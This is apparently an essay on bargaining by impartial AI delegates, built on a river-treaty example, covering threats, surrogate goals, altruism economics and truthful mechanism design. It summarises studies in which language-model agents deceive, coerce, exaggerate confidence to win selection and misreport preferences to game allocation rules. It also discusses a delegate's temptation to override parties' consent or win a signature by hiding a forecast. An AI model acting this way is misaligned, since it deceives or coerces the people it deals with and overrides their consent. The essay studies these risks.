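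Resisting pressure in the individual case is probably the hardest requirement for an impartial delegate. If the upstream state has already bound itself, the policy has failed to deter it, and the delegate must again choose between losing $10 million and losing $35 million. A delegate that recalculates at this point will yield, and a counterpart that expects this has no reason to believe the policy. The delegate must therefore be willing to refuse even when it knows that the villages will flood. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that an agent might do this by using an *updateless* decision theory, under which it follows the policy that was best in advance and may ignore evidence that a threat is credible.

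Such a policy can still lower welfare if threateners misjudge it. If every threat that is still made ends in a flood, refusing does less harm than yielding only when it deters more than five in seven of the threats a yielding delegate would attract.

The prospect of retaliation could strengthen deterrence. Suppose the downstream state could respond to a flood by doing $15 million of damage upstream, at a cost of $5 million to itself. If the upstream state expected this, it would threaten only if it thought the downstream state was more than 50% likely to yield, up from 20%. But to an impartial delegate, retaliating after a flood would only add $20 million of damage. Bernheim and Stark argue that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be very reluctant to punish a betrayal. Povey (2011), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, identifies an opposing effect, that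 altruists are also less tempted to do harm. This makes an altruist a safer counterpart but does not help it deter a partisan.

Malice, like the spite discussed earlier, raises a bargainer's share. In Guha's *Malice in the Rubinstein bargaining game* (2016), the malicious bargainer receives a fixed benefit in every round in which the other player gets nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a benefit worth 5% of the pie, the responder's share rises from 47% to 74%. A malicious bargainer can hold out because it enjoys the other side's losses during a delay, whereas an impartial delegate counts those losses as its own.

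### Language models under pressure

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on how AI agents respond to pressure. Pairs of language models had to arrange a one-hour meeting for two team leads. Each model represented one lead, so neither was an impartial delegate. In each of the 50 pairs of calendars, one lead's preferred time clashed with an existing commitment of the other's, and exactly one slot was acceptable to both.

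One model in each pair, the target, always had the same instructions. The other, the influencer, was told either to negotiate fairly or to win its preferred slot by persuasion, deception or coercion. For coercion, it could file a permanent critical review of the target's principal or report the target for misconduct, which might lead to its suspension. Six models took turns as influencer against three targets. Each cell below gives the share of runs that ended on the influencer's preferred slot, followed by the share that ended without a deal:

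| Target | Fair negotiation | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% / 0% | 1% / 62% | 53% / 25% | 13% / 83% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% / 0% | 47% / 23% | 82% / 2% | 79% / 20% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 8% / 0% | 62% / 19% | 84% / 6% | 73% / 26% |

Coercion helped the influencer against the two targets that usually gave in, but hurt it against Claude. Smith and colleagues gave the influencer 1 point for its preferred slot, half a point for another acceptable slot and nothing for an undesirable slot or no meeting. Against Claude, influencers averaged 0.50 points when they negotiated fairly. The coercion results imply an average of only about 0.15. An influencer that knew this in advance would have done better to negotiate fairly, which is how a known policy of refusal is supposed to deter threats. But coercion usually left Claude's principal without a meeting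 too.

Claude was willing to compromise when influencers tried persuasion. It offered a mutually acceptable slot in 94% of those runs, but most of these negotiations still failed because the influencer held out. Claude was much more vulnerable to lies than to coercion, so a delegate that refuses threats may still give in to a counterpart that invents a reason to yield. In the study's other tests of all three methods, where one agent sought approval from an AI reviewer, deception again had the largest effect and coercion the smallest.

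Smith and colleagues warn against comparing the coercion results directly with those for persuasion and deception, for two reasons. First, they meant to allow 12 messages per negotiation, but an oversight limited the coercion runs to 8. Every coercion run without a deal stopped at this limit, and some might have ended in agreement with more messages, so they treat the measured benefit of coercion as a minimum. Second, they forbade coercive influencers to give up their preferred slot or propose alternatives, so the target could only give in or have no meeting.

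The influencers also differed in their willingness to threaten. Across the study's four tests of coercion, the two Claude models made a threat in only 21 of the 4,461 runs in which they were told to coerce. Smith and colleagues gave the influencers their means of coercion, so the results show how models used leverage but not whether they could acquire it. The researchers also did not control for the possibility that models behaved differently because they recognized a test.

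### Giving threats a harmless target

The failed negotiations show what can happen when neither side backs down. In a scheduling dispute, the result is a missed meeting, but on the river it would be a flood. A *surrogate goal* is meant to reduce this harm. The principal makes its delegate care about something harmless, in the hope that threateners will target that instead. According to *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, a reading list from the Center on Long-Term Risk, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the term in 2017.

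In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines Alice, an agent who faces death threats. She changes her goals so that she also strongly wants to prevent a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 centimeters across from existing. An extortionist can then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. Alice may still hand over money, but if she refuses and the extortionist follows through, she survives.

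In the river example, the upstream state could threaten to burn $5 million of its own money, which would cost it as much as causing the flood. The downstream delegate would have to treat the burning as if it were as bad as the flood, and so yield at the same 29% threshold. If it refused and the upstream state followed through, the loss would be $5 million instead of $35 million. This surrogate goal has to be added to the delegate's concern for welfare, because an ordinary impartial delegate would see that burning the money does less damage than giving up the water and would always refuse. The upstream state would then go back to threatening the flood.

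Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, tried to produce this behavior in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios with GPT-4's help and corrected them by hand. Each had an ordinary threat, such as spending $100 on negative advertising, and a surrogate threat to burn the same amount. They compared four methods:

- **Prompting:** instructions explained surrogate goals and told the model to adopt one.
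- **Fine-tuning:** further training taught the model to respond to surrogate threats as it had responded to ordinary ones.
- **Three steps:** the model checked for a surrogate threat, translated it into the corresponding ordinary threat and responded to the translation. Each step took place in a separate context, so the final response could not be influenced by the knowledge that the real threat was harmless.
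- **Three steps with a trained translator:** a fine-tuned model did the translation.

Oesterheld and colleagues measured fidelity by comparing how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change with how often it had given in to the ordinary threat before. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results. For example, a scenario in which a model gave in to negative advertising 40% of the time before the change and to burned money 50% of the time after it would score 0.1² = 0.01. They sampled 20 responses per scenario and corrected the estimate for sampling error.

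Fine-tuning matched the original behavior best, with the three-step method close behind and simple prompting far worse. The comparison between the top two is uncertain because Oesterheld and colleagues fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. That model often refused to translate threats, so the three-step method produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

The three-step method had the fewest side effects. In 1,216 situations where money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' behavior by roughly 1–5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Simple prompting changed it by a little over 5% when models could reason before answering and by more than 10% when they could not. Prompting also lowered Claude 3 Opus's scores on general ability tests, apparently because the model refused more questions.

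These models were old by 2026, and their ordinary responses to threats were not very sensible. In early trials, some never gave in, while even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. Oesterheld and colleagues had to adjust the instructions to get behavior worth copying. The scenarios also allowed only giving in or refusing. If the downstream state could build flood defenses, for example, the corresponding response to burned money would be unclear.

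The experiments tested only the target of the threat, so they do not show whether a threatener would switch to the surrogate. The threatener would have to believe that the delegate really cares about burned money, and the new threat would have to be about as attractive as the old one. Baumann warns in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that the two sides will often lack the information to judge this. If the surrogate is a less attractive target, the threatener may return to the original. If it is more attractive, the principal will face more extortion. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the delegate slightly less willing to yield to ordinary threats, which would give threateners a reason to switch. But a threatener who overlooks the surrogate would then face a delegate that is more likely to refuse.

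Surrogate goals are also harder to use when a threat would harm several parties. Baumann notes that if Alice's relatives also want her to live but each adopt a different surrogate goal, a death threat still puts pressure on the whole family, while a threat to make Alice's sphere affects only her. Threatening a flood has the same advantage for the upstream state because it puts pressure on both the downstream delegate and the villages' government. A threat to burn money would affect only the delegate, unless the government had adopted the same surrogate goal.

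## Who moves last: when generosity disciplines a selfish party and when it rewards one

An impartial delegate finds threats hard to resist partly because it responds after its counterpart has acted. But responding last can also be an advantage, because a selfish counterpart may have good reason to behave well if the delegate controls money and shares it out at the end.

*Samaritan versus rotten kid* (Dijkstra, 2007) points out that two ideas from the economics of altruism, both from the mid-1970s, give opposite advice to a generous party dealing with a selfish one. Gary Becker's *rotten kid theorem* implies that the generous party should wait until the selfish one has acted, while James Buchanan's *Samaritan's dilemma* implies that it should settle its gift beforehand.

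### The rotten kid theorem

In *A Theory of Social Interactions*, Becker (1974) considered a family whose head cares enough about the other members to give money to all of them. Suppose a selfish child can do something that lowers the child's own income but raises a sibling's by more. This makes the family richer, and if the head spends part of any increase on each member, the child ends up better off too. Even a "rotten kid" therefore gains by maximizing the family's total income. Becker applied the same reasoning to a charitable person and the people they support, so the parties need not be related.

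On the river, suppose the downstream state's impartial delegate controls $80 million and the upstream state has $20 million. An extra dollar does more good for whichever side has less, so the delegate evens out the cash at the end of each year. Normally it pays $30 million, which leaves each side with $50 million. (The figures in this example and its variations are our own calculations.)

The upstream state could run its turbines on a schedule that earns it $10 million and costs the downstream farms $20 million, and without the year-end payment it would. With the payment, the two sides would share $90 million instead of $100 million, and the upstream state would end up with $45 million instead of $50 million. So it rejects that schedule, although it cares nothing for the farms. It would also spend $10 million on flood warnings that save the farms $20 million, because each side would then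 end up with $55 million.

The delegate needs no credible commitment here, since evening out the cash is what it wants to do anyway.

### The Samaritan's dilemma

Buchanan's 1975 essay *The Samaritan's Dilemma*, reprinted in the *Independent Review* in 2025, describes the opposite danger. The Samaritan gives money to someone who then chooses not to work. According to an essay in ProMarket, Buchanan thought the recipient would start working if the Samaritan stopped giving, but the Samaritan would first have to watch someone go hungry. Buchanan believed people had become too "soft" to do that.

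Buchanan distinguished active and passive versions of the Samaritan's dilemma. In the active version, a Samaritan who gives also wants the recipient to work. In the passive version, which Dijkstra models, the Samaritan does not object to idleness itself, and this is closer to an impartial delegate's position. The recipient works too little because earning less makes them needier, and the Samaritan gives more to needier people.

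Suppose the upstream state spends its $20 million on a palace beside the dam. The palace cannot be sold, and the prestige it brings is worth only $12 million to the government. The upstream state now has no cash, so the delegate pays it $40 million instead of $30 million. It ends with $40 million and the palace, for a total of $52 million instead of $50 million. The downstream state ends with $40 million, and the combined value falls from $100 million to $92 million.

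The extra payment refunds half of the palace's $20 million price. The upstream state therefore gains from buying the palace if it values it at more than $10 million, although the purchase is a waste if it values it at less than $20 million.

This works only if the delegate equalizes cash and ignores the prestige. If it counted the prestige as cash, it would pay $34 million, each side would end with $46 million, and the upstream state would not build. A delegate that maximizes total welfare may ignore the prestige knowingly. Suppose each side's welfare is the square root of its cash in millions, and the palace adds 0.9 to upstream welfare however much cash the state has. Total welfare is then highest when the cash is equal, with or without the palace, so the delegate pays the $40 million even if it sees exactly what its counterpart has done. Building the palace raises upstream welfare from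 7.07 to 7.22 and lowers the total from 14.14 to 13.55.

### What separates the two cases

If the delegate commits in January to pay $30 million whatever happens, the upstream state will have $50 million without the palace and only $42 million with it, so it won't build. But a fixed payment also removes the penalty for the selfish turbine schedule. The table gives the final value to the upstream state, then to the downstream state, in millions of dollars:

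| Upstream state's choice | Delegate evens out the cash last | Delegate commits to pay 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither act | 50 / 50 | 50 / 50 |
| Selfish turbine schedule | 45 / 45 | 60 / 30 |
| Palace | 52 / 40 | 42 / 50 |

Dijkstra proves a general version of this pattern. An altruist who moves first can get its preferred outcome only if, at that outcome, a selfish party's choice has no net effect on anyone else. The palace meets this condition once the payment is fixed, but the turbine schedule does not. An altruist who moves last can get its preferred outcome only if the selfish party cannot change how much the altruist must give up per unit of benefit to that party. The turbine schedule does not affect this rate, but the palace does, because a state with less cash gets more welfare from each dollar.

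A delegate that faces both temptations could commit to pay $30 million minus any damage to the farms. The upstream state would then end with $40 million if it ran the selfish schedule and $42 million if it built the palace, so it would do neither. However, someone would have to measure the damage.

Becker did not discuss the order of moves. According to Dijkstra, the economist Jack Hirshleifer first pointed out in 1977 that the theorem requires the head of the family to act last. Hirshleifer cited King Lear, who gave his kingdom to his daughters before he found out how they would treat him.

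The generous party must also control enough of the money. *The Rotten Kid Theorem* (Bergstrom, 2005) assumes that the head is rich enough to give something to every member whatever the members do. In our example, suppose the delegate starts with $55 million and the upstream state with $45 million. If the upstream state runs the selfish schedule, it will have $55 million and the downstream side $35 million. The delegate can withhold its payment but cannot take money from the upstream state, which therefore ends up with more than the $50 million it would get by behaving well. To deter the selfish schedule, the delegate must start with at least $60 million of the $100 million.

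The hardest condition to meet is that the generous party can redistribute all the benefits. Bergstrom (1989), in *A Fresh Look at the Rotten Kid Theorem*, showed that the theorem fails without *transferable utility*, which means that one party can pass welfare to another at a fixed rate. When the head hands out money, each member's welfare must take the form

welfare = A × money received + B

Here A and B can depend on what everyone does. B can differ between members, but A must be the same for all. So a selfish member can make money more or less useful to everyone, but cannot make the next dollar more useful to itself than to a sibling.

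Few real situations fit this form. Bergstrom notes that the theorem can fail when people value leisure as well as money, since a child can get a larger gift by working less. It can also fail when people choose between spending now and saving, or face all-or-nothing decisions such as whether to move. A selfish child may even reduce the family's income if doing so makes it cheaper for the parent to help that child than a sibling.

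### How both sides can end up worse off

The upstream state gains from building the palace, but both states could do better without it. They could divide the $100 million so that the upstream state got $53 million and the downstream state $47 million, compared with $52 million and $40 million if the upstream state builds. The upstream state cannot count on this deal, because a delegate that decides last will split the money equally, giving each state $50 million.

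The altruist may also cause waste because, as Bernheim and Stark argue, it may do something undesirable to discourage later exploitation. For example, the delegate could put $50 million of its $80 million into an investment that will return only $46 million to its own side, after the year-end payment. It then has $30 million available to give. If the upstream state builds the palace, it will end with at most $42 million. If it doesn't, the delegate will pay $28 million and each side will have $48 million. The delegate wastes $4 million to prevent the upstream state from wasting $8 million, so an impartial delegate would make the investment if it had no better way to bind itself. Yet both sides would be better off with neither the investment nor the palace, at $50 million each.

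Committing to a fixed payment avoids this waste if the delegate can keep to it. Once the palace is built, the upstream state will have $30 million in cash after the promised payment, and the downstream state will have $50 million. Giving the upstream state another $10 million would raise total welfare, but the delegate must refuse. Buchanan called the willingness to hold out in such cases strategic courage. *Altruism and Strategic Courage*, which adds altruism explicitly to Buchanan's model, finds that more altruistic Samaritans are less likely to show this courage.

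Rules can help when a donor lacks the courage to withhold aid. In *Aid, ethics, and the Samaritan's dilemma*, Skarbek (2016) argues that constitutional rules reduced the dilemma for an association that governed poor relief in Chicago from the 1850s to the 1880s. The conditions a donor attaches to aid also matter. *On the Samaritan's Dilemma, Foreign Aid, and Freedom* (2018) models a donor country that wants both economic reform and greater freedom in the country it helps. Pursuing both goals can make the dilemma worse, even if the donor sets targets for freedom. A policy focused on freedom alone could solve it, but the donor would have to restrain the altruism behind its economic aid.

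### A delegate that bargains without a budget

Most AI delegates will have no money to share out after a deal. The downstream delegate can propose and accept terms, but it cannot punish a selfish turbine schedule by cutting a payment at the end of the year. It usually doesn't act last either, because the upstream state will still be operating the dam long after both sides have signed. Like Lear, a delegate that makes all its concessions at the signing has little left to withhold if the other side then acts selfishly.

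A delegate without a budget can still face the Samaritan's dilemma, because it can offer better terms in place of a gift. In our earlier bargaining example, an impartial delegate conceded 95% of the pie instead of 85% when each share did twice as much good for the other side. If the upstream state can make itself needier before the talks, perhaps by spending its reserves on the palace, it can expect a similar concession. The delegate may therefore reward need that its counterpart has created, and it has no means to discipline selfish conduct.

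The downstream government can partly correct this through the structure of the treaty. If it pays for late-summer water releases, it can pay after each summer's release instead of in a lump sum at the signing. It could also base the terms on the upstream state's finances from several years earlier, so that recent spending doesn't affect them.

### A delegate that allocates a fund

An AI delegate that allocates a fund is much closer to Becker's head of the family, because it acts after the claimants and controls the money. However, its generosity can become easier to exploit as the number of claimants grows.

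Becker observed that a generous head insures the family against disaster. If one member loses half their income, the whole family shares the loss, so a member who earned only a tiny part of the family's income loses almost nothing. This insurance also covers losses that people bring on themselves. Suppose ten districts along the river have $20 million each, and an impartial delegate uses a $300 million fund to raise each to $50 million. If one district first spends its $20 million on a palace it values at $12 million, the delegate's payments spread the cost over all ten. That district ends with $48 million in cash plus the palace, a total worth $60 million to it.

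Every district has the same incentive, whatever the others do. If all ten build, each ends up with $30 million and a palace worth $12 million, a total of $42 million, and is worse off than if none had built. A fixed grant of $30 million each would prevent this, because a district that built would then bear the full cost.

A fixed grant does not deter a district from harming the others. If the district gains $10 million by doing $20 million of damage to them, it keeps the whole $10 million. Equalization would leave it worse off, though only by $1 million. Dijkstra's conditions therefore suggest fixing grants in advance when claimants' choices mainly affect themselves, and setting them after claimants act when those choices mainly affect others.

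Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested ways of allocating a common pool of money to people whose choices affected others. The 640 participants played in groups of four. In each round, a manager divided the pool among the four players, who each decided how much of their share to return. They kept the rest, and the returned money grew by 40%, up to a limit on the size of the pool.

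Under one rule, the manager divided the pool equally regardless of what players had returned. Only 5% of these groups still had all four players active after 40 rounds, and the pool usually collapsed. The rotten kid theorem would not have predicted success here, since the manager could not redistribute what players had already kept. A second rule gave each player a share proportional to what they had just returned. It kept 60% of pools going to the end, but never with all four players active, because anyone who returned nothing was permanently out of the game.

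An AI manager did better than both. Koster and colleagues trained it to maximize the players' total earnings, using simulated players that imitated people. With real players, it kept 65% of the pools going to the end, and all four players were still active in 55% of those. The players earned about 150% more than under the proportional rule. The manager gave less to people who returned little, but usually let them back in quickly. Although its objective was impartial, its generosity was conditional because its training took account of how players would respond over many rounds. The researchers then built a simpler rule that copied its approach, performed about as well, and was more popular with players.

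Unconditional generosity can sometimes encourage cooperation by building trust. *Who Saves us From Risk?* (2024) found that people cooperated more in an investment game when altruists shared out the proceeds at their own expense. But players in a group with one altruist also kept investing with a selfish agent, who may have benefited from the altruist's reputation.

A fund manager must also stick to its rule when someone tries to influence it. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 language models assign tasks to 12 smaller models, and counted each task as a benefit to the model that received it. Most managers favored output over equality, but prompts with threats or temptations made their allocations more equal and less productive. The recipients could not adapt their behavior to the allocations, so the experiment does not test whether any allocation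 rule would have disciplined them. It does suggest that claimants who could send such messages might gain a larger share without burning any money.

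## Private information: why partisans exaggerate and what voluntary agreement costs

An impartial delegate needs to know what each outcome is worth to each side. The examples so far have assumed that it does, but it often has to ask. A partisan that understands how the delegate will use its answer can gain by overstating its needs.

Suppose the downstream state, the fishing villages and the upstream state let the impartial delegate decide what share of the reservoir to hold back for the turbines each summer. Their ideal shares are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and each party's loss is the squared distance between the outcome and its ideal. The mean of the ideals, 0.4, minimizes the total loss, so the delegate asks each party for its ideal and averages the answers.

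The upstream state can exploit a delegate that takes stated needs at face value. If it reports 1 instead of 0.6, the outcome moves from 0.40 to 0.53. Its own loss falls from 0.040 to 0.004, but the total loss rises from 0.080 to 0.133.

The others may exaggerate in turn. If the downstream state reports 0 and the villages report 0.2, the outcome returns to 0.4, and no party can gain by changing its report. But the parties would send the same three reports if the upstream state's true ideal were 0.9, which would make the best share 0.5. Once everyone exaggerates, the delegate cannot learn the parties' true ideals from their reports.

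### Rules that remove the reason to lie

The delegate could instead choose the median, the middle of the three reports. The upstream state then gains nothing by reporting 1, because the middle report is still 0.4. It can move the outcome only by reporting less than 0.4, which makes the outcome worse for it. For the same reason, the downstream state can't gain by exaggerating, and the villages already have their ideal.

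The median is robust to exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far away the other reports are, but an impartial delegate is supposed to take that distance into account. If the upstream state's ideal really were 0.9, the total loss would be 0.29 under the median and 0.26 under the mean. The median would also stay at 0.4 even if that share ruined the farms and the other parties barely cared.

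The median also depends on each party having one ideal and liking outcomes less the further they are from it. Many choices lack this structure. If the villages want no dam but expect that option to lose a vote, they may do better by voting for the low dam to stop the high one. The *Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem*, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, applies to any voting rule that can produce at least three outcomes when voters may rank them in any order. Under such a rule, either one voter always gets their favorite outcome, or someone can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking.

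### Charging parties for their influence

Payments offer a way around this result if each party values money at a constant rate. Under the *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism*, each party reports what every option is worth to it, and the option with the highest total is chosen. Each party then pays an amount equal to the loss that its participation causes the others.

Suppose the high dam is worth $30 million more than the low dam to the upstream state. The low dam is worth $20 million more to the downstream state and $5 million more to the villages. The high dam is chosen because $30 million exceeds their combined $25 million. Without the upstream state, the others would have had the low dam, so the upstream state pays the $25 million they lose and keeps a net gain of $5 million. The others pay nothing because neither of them changed the result.

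The downstream state no longer gains by exaggerating. If it claims that the low dam is worth $40 million to it, the low dam wins by $45 million to $30 million. But the downstream state must then pay $25 million, which is the upstream state's loss of $30 million minus the villages' gain of $5 million, for a result worth only $20 million to it.

According to *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (2025), the VCG mechanism is attractive because honesty is always a best strategy, honest parties do not lose by taking part, and the outcome is efficient. VCG belongs to a wider family of payment rules. *Incentives and Incomplete Information* (d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, 1979) notes that the family's general form is identical to a compensation principle Henri Smets proposed in 1973 for cross-border pollution.

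One weakness is that the payments usually do not balance. The upstream state's $25 million cannot go to the downstream state and the villages as compensation, because that would give them a reason to inflate it. If the downstream state claimed $24 million instead of $20 million, the high dam would still win, but the upstream state would pay $29 million. The money must therefore go to someone whose reports cannot affect the amount. If no such recipient exists and the money is wasted, the parties gain only $5 million in total, compared with $25 million from building the low dam with no payments.

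VCG is also vulnerable to collusion. Suppose the downstream state and the villages each claim that the low dam is worth $40 million to them. The low dam then wins by $80 million to $30 million. Either claim alone would have been enough, so neither party changed the result and neither pays anything. Their collusion secures the worse dam and reduces global welfare by $5 million.

### What the right to refuse costs

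In a sale, the payments fall short instead of leaving a surplus. Suppose the upstream state can sell a summer's water to the downstream state. The water is worth *s* to the seller and *b* to the buyer. Each knows its own value but only that the other's is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The sale raises total welfare whenever *b* exceeds *s*. This happens half the time, with an average gain of 1/3, so a rule that made every worthwhile sale would produce an expected gain of 1/6, or 0.167.

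Under VCG, the buyer would pay *s* and the seller would receive *b*. An outsider would have to supply the difference, which is the entire gain from the sale. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no other voluntary rule can achieve full efficiency here with a smaller subsidy. More generally, if the possible values of buyer and seller overlap and vary continuously, no bargaining procedure can do all of the following:

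- complete every worthwhile sale and no others
- pay for itself
- satisfy the participation constraint, so that each party expects no loss once it knows its own value.

No cleverer procedure can avoid this result. Any procedure in which the parties bargain strategically has an equivalent in which they report their values honestly and a coordinator does the strategic bargaining for them. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to examine procedures with honest reporting to cover all the others, including any that an AI delegate might invent.

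The cost comes from what each side must receive to be honest. A buyer who values the water highly could pretend to value it less, so the rule must leave it enough of the gain to make this unattractive. With these values, the buyer must keep 1 − *b* on average over all sales, and the seller must keep *s*. The sales can cover both amounts only if

*b* − *s* ≥ (1 − *b*) + *s*, so *b* − *s* ≥ 1/2

This must hold on average, not for each sale. If every worthwhile sale goes ahead, the average gap is only 1/3, so the rule must exclude some of the least valuable sales. The best rule excludes those with a gap below 1/4, which raises the average to exactly 1/2. A sale then takes place in 9/32 of cases, and the expected gain is 9/64, or 0.141. This is about 84% of the gain if every worthwhile sale went ahead, although 44% of worthwhile sales don't take place.

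A simple game achieves this result. Each side writes down a price, and if the buyer's is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, the seller asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4 and the buyer offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the water is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for 0.52 and the buyer offers 0.48, so they don't trade and miss a gain of 0.2. A fixed price of 0.5 that each side could only accept or refuse would remove any reason to exaggerate, but the average gain would be only 1/8, or 75% of the full gain.

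The theorem does not apply when everyone knows that a deal is worthwhile. If the water were always worth more than 0.6 downstream and less than 0.5 upstream, both states would accept a fixed price of 0.55. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* describes other ways to reduce or avoid the loss. Trade becomes nearly efficient as the number of buyers and sellers grows, and it can be fully efficient between two parties if the expected gains are large and a third party covers the budget gap. Two states on one river could not easily arrange either of these.

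### An impartial buyer and a partisan seller

Myerson and Satterthwaite assume that both sides will misreport when it benefits them. An impartial delegate changes this. Suppose it buys for the downstream state in the midpoint game, and the partisan seller knows its objective. The impartial delegate doesn't care about the price, only about whether worthwhile sales go ahead. Our own calculation gives these expected gains:

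| Buyer's delegate | Buyer's side | Seller's side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.141 |
| Impartial, but never offers more than *b* | 0.037 | 0.111 | 0.148 |
| Impartial, unrestricted | 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 |

The seller asks for 1/3 + 2*s*/3 in both impartial cases. The unrestricted delegate knows this is an exaggeration, so it offers 1/3 + 2*b*/3, which is more than the water is worth to its own state. Every worthwhile sale then goes ahead, but the seller receives the entire gain. If *b* is 0.4 and *s* is 0.3, the downstream state pays 0.57 for water worth 0.4.

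Impartiality lowered total welfare in the square-root bargaining example, but it raises the total here because a dollar is worth the same to both sides and the main danger is a failed sale. The share that the delegate's principal loses is therefore only a concession to the other side. But the unrestricted delegate achieves full efficiency by violating the participation constraint of its principal, the downstream state, which expects a loss whenever *b* is below 2/3. If the delegate never offers more than *b*, the total is still higher than with two partisans, and the downstream state never pays more than the water is worth to it.

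### Full efficiency without the right to refuse

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet found a way for partisans to achieve full efficiency without a subsidy. Each party receives a payment equal to the benefit its report brings the others, averaged over everything they might report. Each party therefore takes the others' expected welfare into account, and honesty is its best strategy if the others are honest too. The other parties fund the payment, so the budget always balances.

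The mechanism gives up the guarantee that each party will still expect to gain once it knows its own value. In the water sale, suppose we add a fixed transfer so that both sides gain equally on average. The buyer then pays the seller

1/4 + (*b*² − *s*²)/2

whether or not the sale goes ahead. If *b* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.5, the seller keeps the water and the buyer still pays 0.17. Before either side knows its value, each expects to gain 1/12. Once they know, a buyer with a value below 0.41 expects a loss, as does a seller with a value above 0.59. Each would withdraw if it could.

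A delegate that maximizes only global welfare therefore has a standing reason to want compulsory participation. The right to refuse reduces the expected total from 0.167 to 0.141, so abolishing it would add 0.026 per sale. This is the simplest case of the temptation to override. It arises even if the delegate has no hostility toward the other parties and estimates their welfare accurately, because its objective assigns no value to their consent.

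The two states could obtain the same gain legitimately by signing a binding treaty before either knows how much water it will need, when both expect to benefit. Holding a state to that treaty in a later summer would not override its consent. But if the delegate hid a forecast showing that one state would lose in order to secure its signature, it would be obtaining consent by deception.

The mechanism also requires information that a delegate may not have. In its simplest version, everyone must know each party's beliefs about the others, and those beliefs must not depend on the party's own value. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet call this condition very restrictive, though they prove that a weaker one is enough when each party has a finite number of possible values. On the river, the condition would fail if a drought could raise the value of water to both states, because a state that found its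 own value high would expect the other's to be high too.

### Assistants that learn from several people

An AI assistant might learn people's preferences by watching what they do instead of asking for reports. This approach can be modeled as an *assistance game*, in which an AI tries to help a person whose preferences it does not know at first. The person has every reason to teach it accurately. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) extends the model to an AI that serves several people and maximizes the sum of their welfare. Each person may then gain by demonstrating false preferences, and the paper shows that an extension of Gibbard's theorem applies to demonstrations as well as votes.

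They tested this in a simulated grid where two people each demonstrated a route and a robot inferred a single set of preferences from both. The second person did best by demonstrating honestly when the two wanted similar things, but when their goals differed, the second person did better with a misleading route that pulled the robot toward their own goals. In a second paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) proved that a computer can find such routes efficiently for a widely used family of learning methods, so the difficulty of working out a good lie offers little protection.

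They propose learning from actions that matter to the person who takes them, so that giving a misleading demonstration leaves that person worse off. With three voters and three options, a third of possible preferences give a voter a reason to act strategically under ordinary plurality voting. That share falls to a ninth if voters also experience the option they choose and care about that as much as about the final result. The penalty for lying may need to be much larger in other settings. In the grid, the strategic person became honest only when they gave their own demonstration about 100 times as much weight as the robot's later behavior.

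In the river negotiation, the delegate could give more weight to how the upstream state has run its existing dam than to what it says the water is worth. This evidence is most reliable if the state did not know that a delegate would later learn from it. Otherwise, the state might run the dam poorly for a year to influence a treaty that will last for decades.

The same problem can arise in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI systems on people's ratings. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that one strategic rater can make the result of an existing method almost arbitrarily bad in the worst case. In the paper's example, the rater overstates a preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The paper also proves that with *k* raters, a method that never rewards misreporting can guarantee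 at most 1/*k* of the best achievable welfare, or 10% with ten raters.

These are worst cases, and further assumptions allow better results. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature, while allowing cautiously for uncertainty. Under their assumptions, raters have little incentive to lie, and the resulting policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and ratings grow. One assumption is that the system can adjust the features independently. This would probably not hold on the river, where the level of the reservoir affects power, floods and fishing together.

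### How language models report and combine preferences

Language models exaggerate when it helps them. In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), agents reported their confidence in a proposed answer. Their stated confidence was 0.218 higher when the system selected the most confident agents than under a neutral request, although the answers and evidence were the same. Among eligible agents, 95.8% crossed the cutoff for selection. Rewarding accurate confidence reduced the increase to 0.070, but 51.6% still crossed. In a further test, where agents had a tool to calculate their payoffs, 75.3% crossed under the accuracy reward alone, compared with 2.1% and 0.8% under two mechanisms that added compensation. This suggests that payment rules can curb exaggeration by AI agents, at least when the agents can see that honesty earns them more.

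Models can also exploit a flawed allocation rule. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examined agents that ranked possible partners under the Boston mechanism, which rewards strategic rankings because it favors those who rank a partner first. In an exploratory analysis, the agents that misreported their preferences got partners they liked better than the ones they would have had if everyone had been honest.

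Some exaggeration is easy to correct. In *Truthful AI Advisors* (2026), eight models advised a receiver whose interests differed from theirs by a known amount. By default, the models reported the truth plus their bias, so a receiver that knew the bias could subtract it. Stronger models could work out a vaguer strategy when told how many categories to use, but using it would have left them worse off in 29 of 32 test conditions. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether they would hide information when vagueness would benefit them. An impartial delegate could try the same subtraction, but a partisan that expected this could exaggerate more.

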